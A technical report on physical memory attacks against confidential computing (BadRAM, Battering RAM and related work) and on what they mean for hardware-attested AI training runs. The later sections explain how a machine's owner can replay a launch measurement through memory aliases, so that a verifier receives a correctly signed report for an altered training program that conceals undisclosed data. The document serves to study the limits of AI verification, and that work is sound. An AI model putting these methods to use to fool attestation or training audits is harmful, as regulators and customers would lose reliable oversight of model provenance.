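# Physical memory attacks on confidential computing when the party giving the attestation owns the hardware

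## Attested training runs and who is trusted in them

Confidential computing is a group of processor features that isolate a program and its data from the other software on a machine, and that let the processor sign a statement about which program it has loaded. Cloud companies offer it so that customers can rent servers without exposing their data to the operator's software. It also interests people who want to check claims about artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer tells a regulator or a customer that a certain checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) came from certain training code and data. The outsider did not watch the run, and the developer may not want to hand over the data. Signed hardware evidence seems to offer a solution. The developer trains inside a protected environment, and the processor signs a record that ties the checkpoint to software the outsider has approved.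 Tools for this are still new. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, lists Mithril Security's AICert, a tool for verifiable training, as still under development in August 2025.

The developer in this example is the prover, who presents the evidence and also owns the machine. The regulator or customer is the verifier, who checks the evidence and decides what to believe. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks (BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop) in which someone with physical access to a server's memory defeats part of the protection. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, have responded to most of this work by pointing out that their guarantees do not cover attackers with such access. A cloud customer can often accept that answer. It is a bigger problem for a verifier reading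 a developer's report on its own training run, because the developer presenting the evidence has the physical access that the guarantees do not cover.

### From loaded software to a checked report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine's software. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, which divides one machine among several virtual machines, can read and write everything inside them, and so can whoever administers it. With a TEE, the processor prevents this by encrypting protected memory as it leaves the chip and running further checks that stop other software from altering it unnoticed. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program, called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual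 machine, including its operating system. A large training job, with its drivers and libraries, fits more naturally in one of these confidential VMs than in an enclave.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from a confidential-computing company, go through AMD's version step by step; in their account the other vendors' designs differ mostly in naming and firmware detail. The hypervisor first asks the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, to load the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time. For each page the secure processor computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the page changes, and folds it into a running value:

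D(n) = SHA-384( D(n−1), SHA-384(contents of page n), address, page type, permissions )

Here D(n) is the value after n pages and SHA-384 is the hash function. Each value incorporates the one before it, so the last value, which is the measurement, depends on every byte hashed, the location of each page and the loading order.

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the kernel's command line, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the virtual machine later reads from a disk or network, which in a training run includes the dataset and quite possibly the training code. The measured software therefore has to check those files itself, for instance by comparing their hashes with values that the measurement covers.

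Once it is running, the confidential VM can request an attestation report (Intel calls it a quote) from the secure processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the platform's firmware versions, some flags describing the platform's state, and 64 bytes that the VM supplies. A verifier can send a random number and require it back in that 64-byte field, which rules out an old report. The VM can also use the field for the hash of a longer document, in which a training program could list the hashes of its data and of the checkpoint it produced. The secure processor signs the whole report with its attestation key, a private key specific to that chip. A chain of certificates links that key to AMD. AMD's root certificate certifies an intermediate one, which certifies the chip's.

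The verifier works through the chain in the other direction. It confirms that the root certificate is AMD's, that each certificate's key signed the next certificate, that AMD has revoked none of them, and that the chip's key signed the report. These checks establish only that genuine AMD hardware issued the report, so the verifier must also check its contents. The measurement has to equal the value that the verifier worked out in advance from the approved software, debugging has to be off, the firmware has to be recent enough, and the random number has to be the one the verifier sent. Working out the measurement in advance is difficult because every build of the software must be identical byte for byte, and a single embedded timestamp is enough to change the result.

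A report that passes every check identifies the software that the processor loaded, but it does not guarantee how that software behaves. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly report the measurement of an image that contains a backdoor. The report also does not cover anything that happened to the virtual machine after launch. To conclude that a checkpoint came from particular data, the verifier has to assume that the approved software ran as written, in memory that nobody else altered. How safe that assumption is depends on who can access the memory.

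### The rented machine and the developer's own

The designers of these systems had a rented machine in mind. A tenant sends its virtual machine to a cloud operator and assumes that the operator's software may be hostile. In the SEV-SNP threat model, a hostile hypervisor can pause, copy and resume the virtual machine, choose which physical memory it occupies and control every device it communicates with, but it should not be able to read the virtual machine's memory or change it undetected. Asad and colleagues note that in today's clouds the same company typically runs the hypervisor and physically hosts the machine. The model distrusts the company in the first role but trusts it in the second, so the tenant still relies on its locks, staff vetting and access records.

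This split makes commercial sense. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel engineers wrote and the company first published in March 2021, describes cloud operators as businesses that want to host other people's workloads but do not want access to them. Such an operator benefits from being locked out. If one of its technicians tampers with a server, they are acting against their employer as well as the tenant.

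When a developer attests a training run on its own machines, the roles fall differently.

| Role | Rented cloud machine | Self-attested training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the software in the confidential VM | Tenant | Developer |
| Administers the hypervisor and firmware | Cloud operator | Developer |
| Owns the hardware and controls the building | Cloud operator | Developer |
| Owns the data in memory | Tenant | Developer |
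| Checks the report and relies on it | Tenant | Regulator or customer |

The prover, operator, administrator and hardware owner are now the same party, which may gain from a false report. The tenant's reason for trusting the physical host no longer applies, but the report format and the verifier's checks are unchanged.

Confidentiality matters much less here, because the developer collected the data, wrote the code and will keep the weights, so it learns nothing new by reading them out of its own server's memory. Keys, however, must still stay secret. On Intel platforms, as Johnson and colleagues describe, a special enclave on the machine creates the attestation key, so the key is only as secure as enclave memory. An owner who extracts it can sign a quote for software that never ran. A confidential VM can also generate its own key pair and place the hash of the public key in its report, so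 that the verifier will accept later messages signed with the private key. An owner who reads that private key out of memory can sign any message, and the verifier will attribute it to the approved software.

The verifier needs integrity. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) defined this to mean that whenever a virtual machine reads a private page, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. An owner who can break that rule might change the training program after the secure processor has measured it, or alter the program's list of the data it has read. The measurement in the report would still be the same as after an honest run.

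In the same paper, AMD noted that tampering with encrypted memory does not by itself compromise a virtual machine, because the software inside must then use the wrong data, and its reaction is hard to predict. AMD also observed that replaying old contents works better if the attacker knows what the original data was. A cloud operator attacking a stranger's workload lacks this knowledge, which is a real obstacle. A developer who owns the hardware chose the software, holds the data and can rehearse the same run on an unprotected machine as often as it likes, so it will know, or can work out, much of what the memory contains.

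### What Intel and AMD exclude

AMD's 2020 white paper, published years before the first of the five attacks, describes SEV-SNP's integrity protection as a defence against software attacks. The design also covers some physical attacks, including "cold boot" attacks, in which someone analyses memory chips offline. It excludes attacks on the memory bus while the virtual machine is running because, AMD said, they are very complex and require significant local access and resources.

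AMD has kept to this position. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025), a bulletin that credits the Battering RAM researchers, it said it planned no mitigations because the exploit was outside its published threat model. Memory aliasing is a state in which two physical addresses lead to the same memory cells. TEE.fail followed four weeks later. It relies on an interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module that observes or alters the signals between them. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepted that the researchers had compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data at runtime, but again declined to provide mitigations.

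Whether a vendor treats an attack as a vulnerability to fix depends on how the attack is carried out, regardless of the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich that also reads confidential VM memory and forges attestation reports, but needs only software. AMD listed that attack in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and issued firmware updates.

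Intel gives more detailed reasons, partly because it once sold the protection that is now missing. The first versions of SGX kept an integrity tree, a hierarchy of check values and counters with its top level on the chip, which let the processor detect altered or outdated memory even when the attacker had physical access to the hardware. This suited small enclaves on single-processor machines, but customers then began to put whole applications inside enclaves, on servers with several processors and far more memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that adding storage on the chip enlarges the protected memory only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree enlarges it eightfold, but the tree itself takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch its levels as well as the data, which slows programs that use a lot of protected memory. Intel's engineers dropped the tree, leaving only a small encryption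 delay on each memory operation.

The paper openly acknowledges what the new scheme gives up compared with the old one. Protection against software attackers is unchanged, but the new scheme no longer provides integrity or replay protection against hardware attackers. It still keeps data confidential from a hardware attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, but not from one who can watch while the system changes the data.

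Intel referred back to this paper in its response to WireTap and Battering RAM. It wrote that the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or anti-replay protection against physical attackers, so it did not plan to issue a CVE. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also urged customers to secure their devices physically. TEE.fail extended the WireTap technique to newer servers with DDR5 memory, and Intel wrote in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position was unchanged. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, after DDRop was disclosed in September 2026, Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

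The exclusion has exceptions. In its TDX white paper, Intel claims a defence against limited forms of physical attack on memory, including modifying, relocating and aliasing its contents, but not against replay. The protection a server provides depends on its settings. Intel (2026) distinguishes logical integrity, which marks who owns each piece of memory, from cryptographic integrity, which adds a keyed check value that can reveal modified or relocated data. Intel recommends the cryptographic mode as additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a check for aliases at start-up, and its attestation reports now record whether that check completed.

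The vendors have a reasonable case. They published the limits in advance, the costs they describe are real, and their customers mostly rent from large operators with a reputation to lose. The researchers object that people understand the product differently. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) says confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and lists people who might get at a server: data centre insiders, someone in the supply chain, and a government that compels access. The researchers have a point about the messaging. The RAND guide repeats a digital asset custodian's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which is nearly the opposite of what Intel and AMD now write in their own bulletins.

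A verifier of self-attested training does not need to settle that argument, because the developer already has the machine and can work on it unobserved for as long as it wants. It does not have to bribe a technician or intercept a shipment. AMD thought the need for "local access and resources" would deter attackers, but the developer already has both. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and adds that owners can demonstrate which platforms they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. That proof reassures a cloud tenant because it places the machine in a known operator's building. When a developer supplies the same proof, the verifier learns that the machine is in the hands of the party whose claim it is trying to check.

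## How server memory encryption works and what it omits

Inside the processor, data is plaintext, both in the cores and in the caches, the small fast memories beside them. Main memory sits on separate modules, and data travels to it in lines of 64 bytes. An outgoing line passes through a memory controller on the processor chip, where an encryption engine encrypts it. The line crosses the memory bus, the wiring between processor and modules, as ciphertext, and the module stores it in that form. On a read, the engine decrypts the line before it reaches the caches. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about SEV-SNP in *Communications of the ACM*, describes one such engine in every memory controller of AMD's server chips. Intel also places its engine directly in the path to external memory.

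Data that a core finds in its cache needs no decryption, which keeps the performance overhead low. Someone with access to the memory bus or modules finds only ciphertext there, since the keys never leave the chip. How much they can do with that ciphertext depends on the encryption method.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's server processors use a method called AES-XTS. AMD's do too from the generation named Genoa onwards, and Asad and colleagues list a close relative, AES-XEX, for the generation before it. AES is a standard cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key, so a 64-byte line contains four blocks. XTS encrypts each of them as follows:

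C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext and E_K1 is AES encryption with the key K1. The operation xor combines two strings bit by bit, and applying it twice with the same string cancels it out. T is called the tweak. The engine computes it by encrypting the block's physical address with a second key, K2, and adjusts it slightly for each of the four blocks in a line. To decrypt, the engine runs the steps backwards, where D_K1 is AES decryption:

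P = D_K1(C xor T) xor T

The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at each address. Without it, every block of zeros would have the same ciphertext, and an observer could map the empty regions of memory. Ciphertext copied to another address also decrypts to random-looking data, because the engine applies the new address's tweak.

T depends on the address and K2, so it stays the same between writes to one address unless the key changes. Intel derives its platform key partly from a value that changes at each reboot, and AMD gives each confidential VM a new random key when the VM starts. A training job that runs for a week without a restart therefore uses the same keys all week, and during that time the ciphertext at a given address depends only on the plaintext.

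Suppose a program stores 0 in a block, changes it to 1, and later changes it back to 0.

| Write | Plaintext | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c0 |
| 2 | 1 | c1 |
| 3 | 0 | c0 |

An observer on the bus cannot calculate the plaintext from c0 or c1, but they can see that the first and third writes stored the same value and that the second stored a different one. If they know from another source that the block started at 0, they also know that it is 0 again. Encryption that reveals repeated values in this way is called deterministic.

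Intel compares the result to a codebook. An observer who sees enough writes can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block, listing the ciphertexts that have appeared there and, where possible, the value each one represents. The dictionary is short when the block holds only a few possible values, such as a flag or a small table index. A block of random data reveals almost nothing because its values rarely repeat. WireTap and TEE.fail extract signing keys by comparing ciphertexts in this way. Software can defend itself by mixing fresh random bytes into a block on every write, but this requires extra storage. Mixing them in only once helps little because, as Intel points out, the observer can still build a dictionary, though a larger one.

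Because the encryption is deterministic, the processor will also accept old data. After the second write, the block should hold c1. If someone who controls the bus or the module supplies c0 instead, the engine computes D_K1(c0 xor T) xor T and gets 0, which the program once wrote there. Decryption raises no error. This substitution of old data is called a replay attack.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

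These two weaknesses affect different security properties. Confidentiality means that someone who sees the ciphertext cannot learn the data. Integrity means that the processor accepts only data that it wrote to that address itself, and detects altered or forged data. Freshness means that the data is the version last written there. A replayed block has integrity in this narrow sense, because the processor did write it, but it is not fresh. AMD's broader definition of integrity, that a read returns either the value last written or an error, also includes freshness.

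AES-XTS provides only confidentiality and cannot detect altered data. Flipping one bit of a ciphertext scrambles the whole 16-byte plaintext block, so an attacker without the key cannot choose the result, but the processor still passes the scrambled block to the program without reporting an error. Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP detects corruption because the scrambled data will fail the application's own checks, but those checks are not part of SEV-SNP, and many programs lack them. In training code, a few corrupted numbers in a large array may well go undetected.

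Freshness matters most to a verifier. For example, a training program might keep a running list of the datasets it has read and sign the list at the end. If the owner can make the processor read a copy of the list from before the last dataset was added, the program will sign a list that omits that dataset. The owner does not need to forge an entry or break the cipher to do this.

### What the first version of SGX did

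SGX provided all three properties while it still had its integrity tree. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the hardware behind the original SGX on desktop and laptop chips. Gueron assumed an attacker who could record all of memory at every moment and overwrite any part of it, including with old recordings.

The main difference from the server design is a 56-bit counter, called a version, for every 64-byte line. The engine advances the version each time it writes the line, and encrypts each block with it:

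C = P xor AES_K(address, block number, version)

The version never repeats while the keys are in use, so the AES output differs on every write. Writing 0, then 1, then 0 produces three ciphertexts with no visible relation, and an observer learns only that three writes took place. Gueron did not try to hide when or to which addresses the processor writes. The engine also uses a separate secret key to compute a 56-bit check value, called a message authentication code, from the ciphertext, the address and the version. An attacker who changes the ciphertext would have to guess the matching check value.

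In the default configuration, the versions take up about 12 MB, far too much to store on the chip, so they have to go in ordinary memory, where the attacker can replay them too. The integrity tree protects them. The engine packs eight versions into a line and computes a check value for that line using a counter from the next level up. Those counters are also packed in eights and protected by the level above, and this repeats up to the top level, whose counters occupy 4 KB inside the processor. Every write advances the counters above it, up to the top level.

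An attacker who restores an old line must therefore also restore its old check value and version. The version's own check value then won't match the counter above it, so the attacker must restore that counter too, and so on up the tree to the counters on the chip, which they cannot change. When the engine finds a mismatch, it discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine has to restart with new keys. An attacker therefore gets one guess at a 56-bit value per restart. Gueron calculated that even if each restart took only a millisecond, a successful forgery would take about two million years on average.

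### Why servers lost it

If none of the tree is in the engine's small cache, reading one line of data requires fetching six lines from memory. Gueron ran a standard benchmark with ten inputs and measured slowdowns between 2.2% and 14%, averaging 5.5%. He called these results preliminary, and the program he chose fitted inside the protected region, which had 96 MB of usable space by default. The results are therefore little help in predicting the slowdown for a server workload thousands of times larger.

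According to the poster *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, encrypted memory grew from 512 MB in client SGX to 1 TB in the server designs, a factor of about 2,000. Each added level multiplies the tree's coverage by eight, so the tree would need four more levels to keep up. Keeping the same number of levels would instead mean enlarging the top, which by Gueron's ratio would increase on-chip storage from a few kilobytes to about 32 MB. His layout also uses a quarter of the region for versions, check values and other overhead, so protecting a full terabyte of data would take about a third of a terabyte more.

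Intel was not alone in deciding against this. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of TEE designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, found that systems built for small memories tend to include integrity and freshness, while most of those built for large ones either omit them or, like Arm's, make them optional. The survey attributes this mainly to performance.

Intel kept replay protection on the link between processors in its multi-processor servers. When one processor needs protected data from memory attached to another, the data crosses this link, which is exposed outside both chips. Johnson and colleagues describe encrypting the link with counters, integrity checks and replay protection. This requires less storage than replay protection for memory, because a link needs only a running count of messages at each end, while memory needs a separate count for every line for as long as that line is stored.

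### Access control as the substitute

Server designs instead protect integrity and freshness from hostile software by controlling writes to memory. Software can change memory only through the processor, which can block or flag the write. If only a page's owner can write to it, the page must contain what the owner last wrote, so the processor doesn't need to keep a record of the contents.

AMD does this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory that virtual machines may use, or about 4 GB per terabyte. Each entry records who owns the page, the address it should have in the owning virtual machine, and whether that virtual machine has accepted it. The hypervisor still decides which physical page each address maps to, but the processor checks the table at the end of each address translation and blocks the access if the entry does not match. If the hypervisor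 tries to write to a virtual machine's private page, the processor raises a fault.

Asad and colleagues trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to swap pages instead. The virtual machine has stored a secret at its address A, which physical page X holds. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same address and redirects A to it. Assigning a page always clears the mark that records the virtual machine's acceptance, so the next access to A causes an exception. Because the virtual machine has already accepted a page for A, it should treat the exception as evidence of a switch and stop. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could alternate between the two pages afterwards, so the protection depends partly on the software inside the virtual machine behaving correctly.

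These checks add less overhead than an integrity tree. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that AMD's third-generation chips slow down by about 4% on a general integer benchmark and 2% on a server Java benchmark, including the overhead of encryption.

The table has no information about a page's contents. An interposer on the memory bus can change data on its way to or from a module without the processor's permission. The page's owner, address and acceptance mark remain correct, so the entry passes the processor's check and the processor reads the altered data. The table's protection also depends on there being no memory aliases, and BadRAM and Battering RAM create them.

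AMD has added a similar control for reading, called ciphertext hiding. The hypervisor could originally read a virtual machine's ciphertext and exploit its determinism from software alone, but ciphertext hiding prevents this on current processors. The feature works inside the memory controller, however, and Chuang and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker who reads the bus directly.

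### Intel's two integrity modes

Intel's equivalent for TDX works on individual 64-byte lines. In logical integrity mode, the processor stores one extra bit with each line to show whether a confidential VM or other software wrote it last. Some platforms keep this bit in server memory's spare error-correction storage, and others in a separate table. When a confidential VM reads a line that other software has overwritten, the bit is wrong, and the processor returns a fixed pattern and marks the data as poisoned. Other software that tries to read a confidential VM's line also gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. Unlike AMD's table, this check lets a hypervisor overwrite a whole line and detects the change only when the confidential VM next reads it.

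Intel needed this bit because it had dropped the tree. According to Johnson and colleagues, the old engine would have caught any change made through an alias, a second address for the same memory, because the contents would have failed the check. Without the tree, Intel had to look for aliases directly. For SGX, the bit reveals an alias that leads into the protected region from outside. Hardware cannot detect an alias between two addresses inside the region while the machine is running, so the firmware searches for those at start-up.

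Cryptographic integrity mode keeps the ownership bit and adds a check value to each line. The processor uses a secret key to compute this value from the ciphertext, the tweak and a few status bits, including the ownership bit, and stores it in the error-correction space. Storing it there avoids extra memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors, making the memory somewhat less reliable. When the processor reads the line, it recomputes the value, and if the two values differ, it returns the fixed pattern and marks the data as poisoned. Because the tweak depends on the address, the check also detects a line that someone has moved.

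The check value is 28 bits long according to Intel's TDX white paper; the company's 2026 paper gives 28 bits in one place and 29 in another. With 28 bits, someone who alters a line without knowing the key has a 1 in 2^28 chance of passing the check, or about 1 in 268 million. This is much weaker than the 56 bits of client SGX. At the rate Gueron imagined, one attempt every millisecond, success would take about three days on average. If restarting the confidential VM after each failure takes a minute, the average rises to about 500 years. A successful attacker would also gain little, because the altered block would decrypt to scrambled data that the attacker could not choose.

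The ratings below are Intel's own assessments of protection against physical attack. Those for the client version come from Johnson and colleagues, and those for the server modes come from the 2026 paper.

| Property | Client SGX | Server, logical integrity | Server, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

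Replay defeats cryptographic integrity without any guessing. In the earlier example, memory holds ciphertext c0 and its check value m0 after the first write, then c1 and m1 after the second. An attacker who recorded the first pair can put both parts back. The processor then computes the check value of c0 at that address and gets m0 again, because the ciphertext, tweak and key are the same as before, so the check passes. A 256-bit check value would protect no better than a 56-bit one, because the attacker supplies a genuine value. The attacker does not need to record anything if the second write never reaches the memory module, as in DDRop, because the old pair is still there.

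Including a counter in the calculation would make m0 out of date as soon as the processor wrote the line again. The processor would then have to store the current count for every line where the attacker could not roll it back. Gueron's tree solved this problem, which is also why restoring freshness on servers takes a lot of resources.

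## Memory aliasing: BadRAM and Battering RAM

The access rules that protect server memory work only if each address maps to a different location in the memory modules. If two addresses map to the same memory cells, software can use one to bypass the rules on the other.

Researchers have created such aliases on servers in two ways. BadRAM, made public in December 2024, changes the size a memory module reports at startup. Battering RAM, from September 2025, uses an interposer that creates the alias after the machine has checked for aliases. On AMD servers, both attacks let an altered confidential VM obtain an attestation report containing the approved measurement.

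### One ignored address bit

A memory module with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, needs two address bits to select one of them. If the module reports that it has eight cells, the processor sends it three bits and treats addresses 0 to 7 as eight separate places, but the module ignores the extra bit.

| Address | In binary | Bits the module uses | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 01 | 1 |
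| 5 | 101 | 01 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 110 | 10 | 2 |

If a module has 2^n cells but reports twice as many, addresses a and a + 2^n both reach cell a mod 2^n.

Suppose address 1 belongs to a confidential VM and address 5 to the hypervisor, but both lead to memory cell 1. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to address 1 but allows it to write to address 5, so the hypervisor's data ends up in cell 1. The VM gets that data when it next reads address 1. The processor applied its rules correctly, but the rules assume that the two addresses lead to different cells.

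The memory is encrypted, so the hypervisor sees only ciphertext at address 5 and cannot choose what the bytes it writes will decrypt to. But it can copy the ciphertext and put it back after the VM has written something new. An alias therefore allows a replay attack from ordinary software, with no device on the memory bus.

### BadRAM: a module that reports twice its size

Every memory module carries a small chip that stores a description of the module, including its capacity and speed. At startup, the BIOS (the firmware that prepares the hardware) reads this description and configures the memory controller to match. Nothing authenticates the description. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) altered it so that modules appeared to have twice their real capacity.

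The full paper is a chapter of *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, the doctoral thesis of Wilke (2025), one of the paper's two lead authors. The researchers spent about $10 on equipment and needed to handle a memory module only once. After that, an attacker with administrator rights can do everything else from software. One altered module per server is enough, and the server contains no added hardware for an inspector to find.

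Under the industry standard, manufacturers should lock the part of the chip that stores the module's capacity. Of the 24 DDR4 and DDR5 modules the team examined, at least two had no lock. The locks on the others did not stop the attack, because the same standard requires them to be removable with physical access to the module. The older DDR3 standard allowed permanent locks, but the researchers got around one by replacing the chip with another device.

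Wilke and his co-authors compare the $10 cost of BadRAM with the $170,000 that an earlier team paid for a commercial DDR4 interposer. The low price matters if the attacker is a cloud technician or someone in the supply chain, but less if the attacker is a developer attesting its own training run, since a company that trains large models could easily have afforded the expensive device. However, the earlier team used its interposer only to record which addresses the processor accessed, and Wilke's team doubted that it was fast enough to change or replay data. For such a developer, the important advance was the ability to change and replay data in memory.

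### Changing the Reverse Map Table

AMD's Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page, is stored in ordinary memory. The processor normally blocks the hypervisor from writing to it. Wilke and his co-authors found that AMD leaves the table unencrypted, so a hypervisor that has an alias for it can change entries at will without replaying old ones.

Memory aliasing removes SEV-SNP's protection against page swapping. Through an alias, the hypervisor can swap the entries for two pages without clearing the marks that show the VM accepted those pages. It then makes the same swap in its own page tables. Because the two records agree, the processor's check passes and the VM gets no warning.

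The researchers swapped two protected addresses in this way on a server with a third-generation AMD EPYC processor. In a separate test, they scrambled the contents of a buffer inside a VM. They did not take over a VM by swapping pages, but cite SEVered for that step, a series of attacks by Morbitzer and colleagues on earlier versions of SEV. Those attacks used page swaps and a service running inside the VM to decrypt its memory, insert chosen data and run code. AMD introduced the Reverse Map Table largely to stop such attacks.

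If a developer used page swaps to insert code into its own training VM, the measurement would not change, because it covers only the launch.

### Replaying a launch measurement

BadRAM can also falsify the measurement itself. While the secure processor loads a VM, it keeps the running hash of the VM's pages in a page of ordinary memory. It encrypts this page with its own key, and the hypervisor is no longer allowed to write to it.

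A replay works only if the key and the address are the same as when the attacker recorded the ciphertext. Each confidential VM has a new key, so ciphertext from one VM cannot be replayed in another. However, the secure processor's own key lasts until the machine restarts, and it encrypts the stored hash of every VM launched in that time. The hypervisor also chooses the physical page where the secure processor stores each hash, so it can supply the same page for two launches in succession.

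Let A be the image that the verifier has approved, B an altered image, and H(A) and H(B) their measurements.

| | Launch of A | Launch of B |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement the secure processor computes | H(A) | H(B) |
| What the hypervisor does through the alias | Copies the ciphertext of H(A) | Replaces H(B) with that copy |
| What happens next | The hypervisor shuts A down | B runs, and its reports contain H(A) |

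The hypervisor does not decrypt anything or learn a key. The chip's real attestation key signs the report, so every certificate check succeeds. The verifier's random number does not expose the attack, because the report is new and only the measurement inside it is out of date. SEV-SNP also lets a VM's owner specify the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor will not start an image with a different one. That check uses the same replaced value, so B passes it.

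Wilke and his co-authors carried out the whole attack on the EPYC server with one altered memory module. They targeted a common arrangement in which a VM first starts a small, measured environment. The VM's owner checks the attestation report and, if it is correct, sends the key to an encrypted disk that holds the rest of the system. The researchers put a backdoor in the small environment, but the report still showed the approved measurement. The owner's side therefore sent the disk key, and the backdoor passed it to the hypervisor. The small environment is no longer accessible by the time the owner can log in, so the owner cannot find the change by inspecting the running VM.

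On SEV-SNP, BadRAM falsifies a measurement and exposes data, including the disk key, which it obtains through the false measurement. A developer attesting its own run would need only the false measurement. Image B could contain a training program that uses undisclosed data but records the data that the developer declared. The program would put the hash of that record in the report's 64-byte field, and the verifier would receive a correctly signed report for a run that differed from the developer's description.

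### Weaker results on SGX and TDX

The same team tried BadRAM on three Intel machines and had much less success. On a small desktop computer with the original SGX, the aliases exposed an enclave's ciphertext. The integrity tree kept the researchers from changing the enclave's memory, but they could see where the enclave wrote because every write changes the line's ciphertext.

To measure this leak, the researchers wrote an enclave that stores data at a random position in a 4,096-byte buffer. Attackers usually observe page faults, which show only that the enclave used the buffer. By comparing the ciphertext before and after the write, the researchers identified the right 64-byte line every time. This can reveal a secret if the location a program writes to depends on it. It does not reveal the data or falsify a measurement.

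Intel's server version of SGX has no integrity tree, but it has the ownership bit and a search for aliases at start-up. When Wilke and his co-authors used an alias outside the protected region to reach memory inside it, the ownership bit took effect and they read only zeros. When they enlarged the region to contain both addresses of an alias, the server failed to start. With an altered memory module installed, a newer server with TDX started but would not run any confidential VM or enclave. They concluded that this server checks all of its memory for aliases. They found no public description of how Intel's check works, so the evidence for it comes from these tests.

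The paper also considers Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a design for confidential VMs that was not yet on sale. Its table of memory permissions is in external memory, like AMD's, and the researchers, who had only design documents to work from, thought it would need an alias check too.

### AMD's check at start-up

The researchers told AMD about BadRAM in February 2024. AMD replied, in a message that Wilke reprints, that invasive physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's guarantees. But it decided to fix BadRAM because the attack was cheap and the fix was relatively easy. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published on 10 December 2024, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-21944 and covers third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors.

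During start-up, the new firmware tests how the memory responds to each address bit and compares the result with the capacity the module reports. In the four-cell example, the firmware could write a random value to address 1 and read address 5, which differs only in the top bit. If the same value comes back, the module is ignoring that bit. A terabyte of memory has 40 address bits, so testing one bit at a time takes about 40 comparisons, while searching every location would take billions.

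The attestation report now includes a flag, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which shows that the check has finished since the last restart and found no aliases. A developer cannot simply set the flag, because it is part of the signed report, but could keep using old firmware, which does not perform the check. The fix therefore protects only verifiers that reject reports lacking the flag.

AMD also recommends modules with locked configuration chips and good physical security. Neither helps against an owner who can remove the locks and controls physical security. In the bulletin, AMD rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 (medium severity), with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. This is accurate for the alias alone, which the attacker uses to overwrite memory without learning a key, but it leaves out the demonstration in which the false measurement led to the loss of the disk key.

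BadRAM doubts that a start-up check is enough against someone who modifies hardware. The check can only find an alias that exists while it is running, so an attacker with a device between the processor and the memory module could wait until it finishes before creating the alias. Wilke and colleagues note that Hopkins and colleagues had already built an interposer for the older DDR3 memory that could redirect accesses to protected addresses. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised the same doubt about Intel's check when they presented BadRAM in May 2025.

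### Battering RAM: an alias that appears later

Four months after that talk, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, including members of the BadRAM team, published a working version for DDR4 in a paper titled *Battering RAM*. Their interposer costs about $50, or less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a switch makes the device start redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

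Unlike BadRAM, Battering RAM can create an alias after the start-up check, on a module that reports its size correctly. With an eight-cell module, for example, the interposer passes on all three address bits at start-up. The firmware writes to address 1, reads a different value from address 5, and correctly finds no alias. Later the attacker switches the interposer on to suppress the top bit, so addresses 1 and 5 both lead to cell 1. ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE stays set despite the new alias, because the machine has not restarted.

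Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. BadRAM cannot exploit it because the false capacity must be in place when the BIOS configures the memory, before the check. *Battering RAM*'s interposer can, because it creates no aliases until after the check. However, the interposer has to stay in the server, where a physical inspection could find it, whereas a BadRAM module looks like any other.

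On AMD servers, the later alias makes the launch-measurement replay possible again. The researchers altered a VM and obtained a report with the approved measurement, even on systems with AMD's fix for BadRAM. As with BadRAM, the false measurement exposes whatever the VM's owner then entrusts to it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on a software attack against EPYC processors, describes Battering RAM as an extension of BadRAM to aliases that appear at runtime.

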